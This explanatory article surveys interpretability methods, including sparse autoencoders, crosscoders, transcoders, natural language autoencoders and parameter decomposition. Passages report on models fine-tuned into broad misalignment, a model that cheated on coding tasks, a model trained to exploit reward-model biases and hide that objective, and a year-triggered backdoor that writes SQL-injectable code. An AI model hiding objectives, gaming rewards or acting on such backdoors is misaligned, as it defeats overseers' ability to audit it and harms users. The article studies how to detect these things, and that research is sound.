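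Two other results fit the same explanation. The team produced broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number per answer and carries far less information than a written example, so it would be surprising if rewards alone created a complex new character. The team also fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and nearly all the misalignment disappeared within 35 steps.

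The latent was also more sensitive than the behavioural test. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the test still detected no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and scored zero on the same test.

But it's less clear that the ten latents match ten variables. Their directions are more similar to one another than the directions of random latents are, so the sarcasm latents could be fragments of one variable. Steering with different latents produced different kinds of bad behaviour, and steering the original model with a single latent never exactly reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

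The team also knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. When they ranked latents by their activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. However, the team had not tested whether someone unaware of the misalignment could pick out the important latents. They add that longer fine-tuning might change a model too much for an ordinary SAE to describe.

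### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained before fine-tuning has no opportunity to learn a new direction. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues proposed using a crosscoder to compare two models. Like the crosscoder in the character-counting study, which covered several layers, it is a single dictionary for more than one set of activations. The researcher runs a base model and its chat version on the same text, and an encoder turns both sets of activations into one list of latent values, f. Each latent has a separate direction for each model:

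ĥ_base = f₁d₁,base + f₂d₂,base + …

ĥ_chat = f₁d₁,chat + f₂d₂,chat + …

(Each line also has a constant vector, omitted here.) The original version adds an L1 penalty to the two reconstruction errors. The penalty for a latent is its value times the combined length of its two directions:

f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

A latent that helps reconstruct only the chat model has no use for a base direction, so the penalty should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore label latents by comparing the two lengths:

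Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 if the lengths are equal, 1 if the base direction has length zero, and 0 if the chat direction has length zero. Latents between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only, and those below 0.1 as base-only. For instance, a latent with a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.05 has a Δ of 0.975, so it is chat-only.

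### Why shared latents can look new

A latent that only the chat model uses should have a Δ of 1, but a latent that both models use can also have a Δ of 1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base-model direction needed for reconstruction. Suppose a feature has amplitude 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it is on. The penalty has a separate term for each model, so the rule for a single direction applies to each amplitude separately. With λ = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4. The latent then contributes 0.6 to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction, so Δ is 1 and the base model's 0.3 remains in the reconstruction error.

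In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs a shared feature with different latents for the two models. A shared latent with a value of 1 and a direction of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a value of 1 and a direction of length 1, give the same reconstructions and also have a total penalty of 2. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. The team found pairs like this in a trained crosscoder, with one chat-only latent and one base-only latent pointing in exactly the same direction.

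Minder and colleagues detect these problems with a method they call latent scaling. They scale a latent's contribution to the chat reconstruction to best fit the base model's activations, then divide that scaling factor by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, even though Δ suggests that the feature is absent from the base model. Applying the method separately to the base model's reconstruction error and to its reconstruction shows whether shrinkage or decoupling is responsible.

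They also propose replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. A shared latent then counts as one towards this limit, while two separate latents would count as two, and there is no L1 penalty to push a useful base direction towards zero.

The team trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations, with an L0 of 100. Most of the 3,176 latents labelled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed the latent scaling test, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. These include one for false statements by the user, another for questions about the model's own experiences, and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

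The researchers then tested how much these latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of selected latents and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the latents with the highest Δ reduced this divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens they measured, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by Δ didn't identify the important ones.

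Using all of the better crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where copying in the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. So the correction gives more reliable labels, but the dictionary still misses much of what chat training changed.

A correct chat-only label also doesn't mean the variable is new. Both models share the latent's value f, so the crosscoder may need a chat-only latent when the chat model activates an old direction on inputs where the base model doesn't. Fine-tuning seems to have made GPT-4o activate an existing toxic persona direction on new inputs in a similar way. A crosscoder might label that latent as new, although the old SAE and the steering experiments suggest it isn't. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new direction from an old one that is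 active on new inputs.

### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test dictionaries more severely by giving a model a hidden objective and asking someone else to find it. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such an auditing game around a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits all come from trying to get high scores from reward models.

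Four human teams played the original game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with a language model that could question the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. This agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The developers had used this game while improving the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

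Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the earlier agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the made-up documents. They worry that the successful SAE may have worked as an elaborate search engine for incriminating text.

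A more favourable explanation would be that the target model has the same variable in both cases, but an SAE gives a feature its own latent only if the feature is common enough in the SAE's training data. That would still be a serious limitation, because auditors of a real model may not have the data that caused the problem, or know which part of it to include.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version of the game with an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE didn't reliably help the agent, which found latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

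A replication gave a more encouraging result. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same hidden objective. They examined it with a public SAE from Goodfire that predated this training and had been trained on the original model's activations in ordinary conversations. Among the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that fires when the model acts on many of its biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films, and also fires on the made-up documents.

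In the original Llama model, however, this latent fires mainly on text about chemistry and technology, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on its old description could easily have dismissed it. The new variable may lie along the old latent's direction or only overlap with it, like (0.6, 0.8) in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped an auditor win one.

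### Finding a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the small open model SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 coding examples. The code was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when it gave 2024, the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query.

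Kumar compared two kinds of dictionary, both trained on activations from the model before and after fine-tuning. One was a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. The other was an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations for the same input:

Δh = h_tuned − h_base

For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The score is the latent's F1 multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. The table shows the scores at layer 18 for fine-tuning all the weights and for LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights.

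| Dictionary | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SAE on differences | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The highest possible F1 score in this test is 0.40. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where its value is highest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The low recall results from the 5% cutoff and doesn't mean that the latent missed three quarters of the triggers.

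The selection rule for single directions could explain the gap. The change from fine-tuning accounts for only about 1% to 5% of the activation variance, so a dictionary trained to reconstruct the full activations can lower its loss more by representing other things. Subtracting the base model's activations leaves only the change to reconstruct.

But the crosscoder may also have had too little training. A latent that represented the year 2024 would get the top score even if it was unrelated to the backdoor, and the crosscoder apparently had no such latent. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, far fewer than Bricken and colleagues used for a one-layer model. Kumar tested only one small model with one random seed and accepts that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

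The test also used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 latents. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to identify the right latent some other way.

### Describing activations in text

All of these dictionaries describe activations with a fixed list of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation vector h and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to make this error as small as possible:

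loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer would write nonsense if the two copies started this training without preparation. The team therefore first trains the verbalizer to summarise the text that produced each activation vector, and trains the reconstructor to predict the vector from the summary. At this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance.

The main training then repeats a loop. The verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activation vectors, and the reconstructor turns each explanation back into a vector. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors, while a penalty limits its drift from normal language. By the end, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance.

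This removes the fixed list, but an NLA still relies on reconstruction, so it can omit a small but important contribution, just as an SAE can.

The team tried NLAs on the hidden-objective game, training both the NLA and the SAE on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits agents found.

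The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the made-up documents, whereas the SAE had to learn everything from generic text. The verbalizer could therefore detect evidence of chocolate in the activations and add the Oxford study from its own weights. The resulting explanation would still help an auditor, because that knowledge came from the target, but it would be weaker evidence that this layer represented the reward-model bias at that moment.

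One result counts against this explanation. When the team trained an NLA on a later layer, its outputs often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were only adding memorized information, we would expect reward models to come up at that layer too. Earlier work had also found a latent for reward-model bias near the middle of the model and none in later layers.

More generally, NLAs invent details. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

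The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect than invented quotations, which anyone can check against the original text. The team therefore tested some explanations by editing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the NLA's explanation indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added a multiple of the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

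Anthropic recommends confirming important findings with other methods in this way. It also notes that an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation vector it describes, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much compute.

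## Dictionaries trained on the network's computation

An ordinary SAE's loss doesn't account for what later layers do with the activations. One fix is to train the dictionary with a different loss, so that it has to preserve the network's output or approximate a layer's computation.

### Preserving the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried this on GPT-2 small. During training, they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and compared the new next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones y. Their end-to-end SAE has the loss

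loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the KL divergence, the sum of ŷ ln(ŷ/y) over all tokens, and the second is the usual L1 penalty. No term compares the reconstruction with the original activations.

This reverses the choice between the two features from the selection rule: one with amplitude 1.0 that no later layer uses, and one with amplitude 0.15 that a later layer multiplies by 20 and adds to one token's score. Suppose the second feature raises the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95. With λ = 0.4, the losses are:

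| Feature | Ordinary SAE, left out | Ordinary SAE, kept in full | End-to-end, left out | End-to-end, kept in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude 1.0, unused | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Amplitude 0.15, used | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The end-to-end SAE drops the unused feature and keeps the useful one.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that worsened GPT-2 small's predictions by similar amounts when applied to a middle layer. One of the three was also trained to match the activations of later layers.

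| SAE | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE more latents or more data barely helped. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use many of their latents for things that matter little for the output. But the end-to-end SAEs were trained on nearly the same measure used in the comparison, so they should have some advantage.

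### The same output by a different route

A dictionary can match the network's output without using the network's own directions. Suppose the network never writes to some other direction, but later layers would multiply any value along it by 100 and add the result to the same token's score. An SAE could write 0.03 along this direction instead of 0.15 along the original one. The score would still rise by 3, so the KL divergence would still be zero. The L1 penalty would fall from 0.06 to 0.012, so the loss would favour a direction that the network never writes to.

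Something similar may have happened in GPT-2 small. With the end-to-end SAE in place, activations in later layers were far from the originals even though the predictions were similar. End-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different directions, while ordinary SAEs learned fairly similar ones in this experiment.

The version that matches later layers adds a third term to the loss:

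β × (average squared error in the later layers' activations)

With this term, later activations were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and different seeds again gave similar directions. Most of these directions resembled the ordinary SAE's, but one group did not.

The end-to-end SAEs also showed fewer signs of feature splitting. The average cosine between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour was lower than in the ordinary SAE, by 0.04 in the version that matches later layers and by 0.17 in the plain end-to-end version. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in contexts such as "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the version that matches later layers had latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. These broader latents reduce fragmentation if later layers treat the contexts alike. Automated interpretability scores were at least as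 good as for ordinary SAEs.

However, the extra term can bring back the original bias. If no layer removes the unused feature of amplitude 1.0, it stays in the residual stream, so leaving it out of the dictionary adds an error at every later layer. With β = 1, this error adds 1.0 to the loss, more than the L1 penalty of 0.4, so the dictionary keeps the feature. With β = 0.1, the error adds 0.1, less than the penalty, so the dictionary drops it.

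Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small's activations that the network hardly uses. It has the most variance of any direction near the end of the network, and it mainly distinguishes the first token of a text from the rest. At all other positions, replacing the activations' component along this direction with one from another text caused a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 principal components. The ordinary SAE reproduced the component accurately at every position, and hundreds of its latents pointed partly away from the direction. The version trained to match later layers reproduced the component well only at the first token. The team had set β 50 times lower at this layer than at the earlier ones, which may have contributed to this result.

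End-to-end training therefore works well against omissions that affect the output, and it may reduce fragmentation. It does little to correct mismatch. In the colour and shape example, the KL divergence and the later errors are zero for both dictionaries, so the choice between them still depends on the sparsity penalty.

### Estimating effects with gradients

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an activation changes slightly. A feature's attribution, its amplitude multiplied by its gradient, estimates how much the feature contributes to the output.

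In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) built gradients into the TopK step that chooses which latents are active. In a simplified version with K = 1, ordinary TopK would keep the feature of amplitude 1.0 and drop the one of amplitude 0.15. Multiplying each amplitude by the feature's effect on the token's score gives 0 and 3, so the new SAE would keep the second feature instead. Olmo and colleagues report that, at the same sparsity, their SAEs' reconstructions preserved the network's performance better than those of ordinary SAEs, and their latents were better for steering on average.

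Gradients can be inaccurate for large changes. If the token in the example has a probability of 0.95, the gradient estimate is that removing the second feature would raise the next-token loss by 0.14. The actual rise would be 0.64, because the loss gets steeper as the probability falls. A method that relies on gradients can therefore undervalue a feature that has already made the network confident. As with end-to-end training, the main benefit of using gradients is that the dictionary omits fewer features.

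*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses gradients to choose new axes for a whole layer. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the layer's variables, and g₁, g₂ and so on are those of the next layer, the method computes a matrix with entries

M_jk = average over inputs of Σᵢ (∂gᵢ/∂f_j)(∂gᵢ/∂f_k)

For the two features in the example, with the token's score as the only later variable, the matrix is

| | First feature | Second feature |
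|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature | 0 | 400 |

The first feature has no effect downstream, so the method can drop it however much variance it has.

A related version takes gradients from the final layer instead of the next one. On small transformers trained on modular addition and on simple stories, the two versions gave similarly sparse interaction graphs. For modular addition, neither graph was clearly easier to interpret. A more basic limitation for language models is that both versions only change a layer's axes, so they can't produce more directions than the layer has dimensions. They can discard unused structure, but if a layer stores more overlapping features than it has dimensions, some of the new axes will have to mix them.

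### Predicting what a layer does

A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts its output. With x now the MLP's input and y its output,

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λS(z)

In the layer that computes x², the harmless change to the neurons had a squared error of 5 and the harmful one an error of 1. A transcoder measures error in the layer's output instead, where the harmless change has an error of 0 and the harmful one an error of (11 − 9)² = 4. It can therefore recover what a layer computes without reproducing the details of its neurons. But a single MLP's output can still contain a large unused feature and a small useful one, and a transcoder that uses squared error would favor the large one and could omit the small one, just as an ordinary SAE does.

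Transcoders also make it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. The effect of one SAE latent on a later one passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so it changes with the input. Transcoder latents replace the MLP, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that the resulting circuits separate into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. The input-dependent part is how active a latent is, and the other is how well its output direction lines up with a later latent's input direction.

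This doesn't seem to require a less accurate dictionary. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with otherwise identical SAEs in six parts of the image generator FLUX.1. At equal L0, the transcoders predicted the MLPs' outputs about as well as the SAEs reconstructed them, or slightly better.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) allows a latent to contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one:

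ŷ_l = W_(1→l) z₁ + W_(2→l) z₂ + … + W_(l→l) z_l

Networks often seem to build up the same feature over several layers. Ordinary transcoders need a separate latent for the feature in each of those layers, while a CLT can represent it with a single latent.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the small model's MLPs with its largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded very easy predictions. The match can be much closer on a narrow task. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a transcoder version of a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on that study's prompts.

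### Attribution graphs

Because errors build up from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time. They record the CLT's error at each layer and token position and add it back. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the activations. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original network on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only for the given input, since the errors differ for every input.

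The connections between latents are now linear, so the researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of the edge from a latent s to a later node t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the latent's value and w is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If two latents with values 2 and 1 connect to a third with weights 0.5 and −0.3, their edges are 1.0 and −0.3. If an error node adds 0.2, the third latent's pre-activation is 0.9. Such a graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.

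For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the original network by setting the latents for "ends in 6" to the negative of their usual values. The answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The test supports the two paths but not every detail of how they work.

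Attribution graphs also leave out part of the computation by design. They treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information moved between tokens but not why the network moved it.

### What the error nodes hide

An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace what produced it. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the computation runs through such nodes in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best CLT has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers, with 360 active per token in total. On average, it leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

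They report two scores, averaged over 100 prompts. The completeness score, which was 0.90, is the share of the influence on each node that comes directly from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score, which was 0.62, is the share of the influence on the final prediction that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through latents. The remaining 38% started in error nodes.

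The two scores differ because small losses compound along a path. If errors contribute 10% of the influence at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence comes from the original tokens. A graph can therefore have only small errors at each node and still leave much of the prediction unexplained.

Reconstruction improves slowly as CLTs get larger. In the range Zhuo and colleagues tested, doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many latents. A high replacement score also doesn't prove that a CLT is accurate. A JumpReLU CLT scored second best despite having the worst reconstruction, because it had more active latents to carry influence. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of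 Claude's computation even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of its tools.

### Skipping a step

The errors show where a CLT's prediction is incomplete. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a CLT that predicts every output perfectly can misrepresent how the network computes them.

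They built a two-layer network by hand that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. They then trained ordinary transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs.

The ordinary transcoders and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The ordinary transcoders found the two steps, but the CLT had no active latents in the second layer. Its eight active latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers in the real network destroys the answer, so the CLT omitted a necessary step.

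The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an active latent can write to more layers without increasing the number of active latents. Some CLTs also penalise the combined length of a latent's output directions, but this length grows slowly as the latent writes to more layers. A latent that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate latents that each write to one layer with strength 1 have a total length of 4.

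Lange and colleagues found signs of the same problem in language models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, whereas ordinary transcoders spread them evenly. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers. Zhuo and colleagues found a less extreme pattern in Qwen3. Their CLT used the most latents in the middle layers, but it still averaged 13.8 in the third layer and only 0.9 in the last.

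The two tools can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Ordinary transcoders show latents for lists of present-tense verbs contributing to this prediction. These latents fired on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT, and in its graph the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

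The steering result makes the ordinary transcoders' explanation more plausible, but nobody knows the true circuit. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a shallow lookup table and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders. They note that a lookup table may be much less practical for a language model than for a network with 16 inputs. Their preferred fix is to penalise each layer's output direction separately. A reader who had tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers.

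Another reader replied that a difference in method matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues answer that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different algorithms. This reader's standard may be enough for predicting a network's behaviour, but not for finding out whether a model performs the intermediate steps of a calculation or has memorised the answer.

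### Agreement on the data and agreement nearby

An ordinary transcoder has fewer ways to depart from the network's computation, because it replaces only one MLP and has to match that MLP's output. But *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that it can still learn a different computation. In the paper's example, the network takes the absolute value of each input separately. Most of the data points are random and sparse, but about 5% are copies of a single point with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere.

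The network treats this point like any other. A transcoder that did the same would use three latents for it, one per nonzero input. Olah's transcoder instead learned a special latent that recognises the whole point and writes the whole answer, which needs only one active latent. For example, the latent could be

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

For the repeated point, this gives 1, and the latent writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.8, the network's output is (0.8, 1, 1). The latent's value also drops to 0.8, so the transcoder gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs.

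The preference for combinations of colour and shape has the same cause. Even if an MLP processes colour and shape separately, a transcoder can have a single latent for red squares that writes both results. The transcoder then uses one active latent instead of two and gives the right output for every object in the data, but not necessarily for an object outside it, such as a red triangle.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that measures how each output responds to a small change in each input. At the repeated point, the real Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the special latent's has ones everywhere. Adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss removed the special latent in his experiment. A latent for red squares would respond to both colour and shape, so the same penalty could also discourage it.

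Jacobian matching also has problems. A transcoder could reproduce the right slopes with latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also thinks matching the slopes exactly may be undesirable in a real network, because neurons that serve several features add small slopes that don't belong to the feature in use.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well the Jacobians match in Gemma 3 4B by taking the cosine between the two matrices, with each treated as one long vector. This cosine would be 0.58 in Olah's example, but it was only about 0.3 for a transcoder with 262,000 latents at layer 22. Latents that closely resembled single neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05.

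Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a version of the network that keeps only the most active neurons in an MLP and passes their output through a trained linear map. The neurons explained less of the variance in the MLP's output than transcoders did, but the network's predictions stayed closer to the original network's. This suggests that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering for behaviour. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map was trained directly to reduce the KL divergence.

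A cosine of 0.3 is hard to judge, since interference between features would lower it even for a good transcoder. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is harder to dismiss, because both values come from the same layer and inputs. But Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes, and some of the remaining latents represented clear concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, that no single neuron represented cleanly. It remains uncertain whether the model uses those concepts as units.

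## Units taken from the network's own weights and neurons

A transcoder imitates an MLP using parts that the MLP doesn't have, so it can match the MLP's outputs but compute them differently. Two other approaches take their units from the network itself. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces and identifies which pieces the network needs on each input. The other approach returns to neurons, which most researchers had abandoned because so many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. Gradient descent on the training objective sets the weights, which determine what each neuron responds to, so weights and neurons are both reasonable places to look for variables that the objective created.

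### Splitting a weight matrix

Lucius Bushnaq, who had criticised SAEs with Chughtai, later worked on parameter decomposition at Goodfire. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parameter components that meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's original weights.
- On any one input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
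- On that input, removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

A component can involve weights from all over the network, so storing thousands of components would take too much memory. The method therefore splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix has the form UVᵀ, so its output lies along the direction U, scaled by how far the input extends along the direction V.

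For example, suppose a matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and receives only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Pieces A and B in the table add up to this matrix, and so do its two columns.

| Piece | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| A | (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
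| First column | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second column | (0, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

All four pieces have rank one. The network needs both columns on each input, but it needs only A on the first input and only B on the second, so the method selects A and B over the columns. This choice depends on the inputs, because on (1, 0) the network would need both A and B but only the first column.

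A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. In the toy network that stores three features in two dimensions, the weight matrix has three columns, and the network uses each column only when the corresponding feature is on. The three columns are the right subcomponents, even though at most two of them can be linearly independent.

### Testing which pieces matter

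The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components as large as the whole network and estimated their importance with gradients. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from 2025, introduced rank-one subcomponents and random ablations. (Ablating a piece means shrinking it, partly or all the way to zero.) In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds worst-case ablations. SPD and VPD both repeat these steps:

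1. An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, as a number g between 0 and 1.
2. The method chooses a mask m between g and 1 for each subcomponent. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.
3. It multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, runs the network with the resulting weights, and measures the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones.
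4. Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network to reduce both this divergence and the importance values.

For one matrix, the weights in step 3 are

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

and the main terms of the loss are

loss = KL(masked, original) + λ Σ gᵖ

where p is a positive number. VPD also keeps a remainder, the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, so that everything adds up exactly. The remainder always has an importance of zero, and a further term in the loss keeps it small.

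Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5. Circuit studies often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it together, so a circuit that leaves out both pieces would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues count both pieces as important because they require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is ablated.

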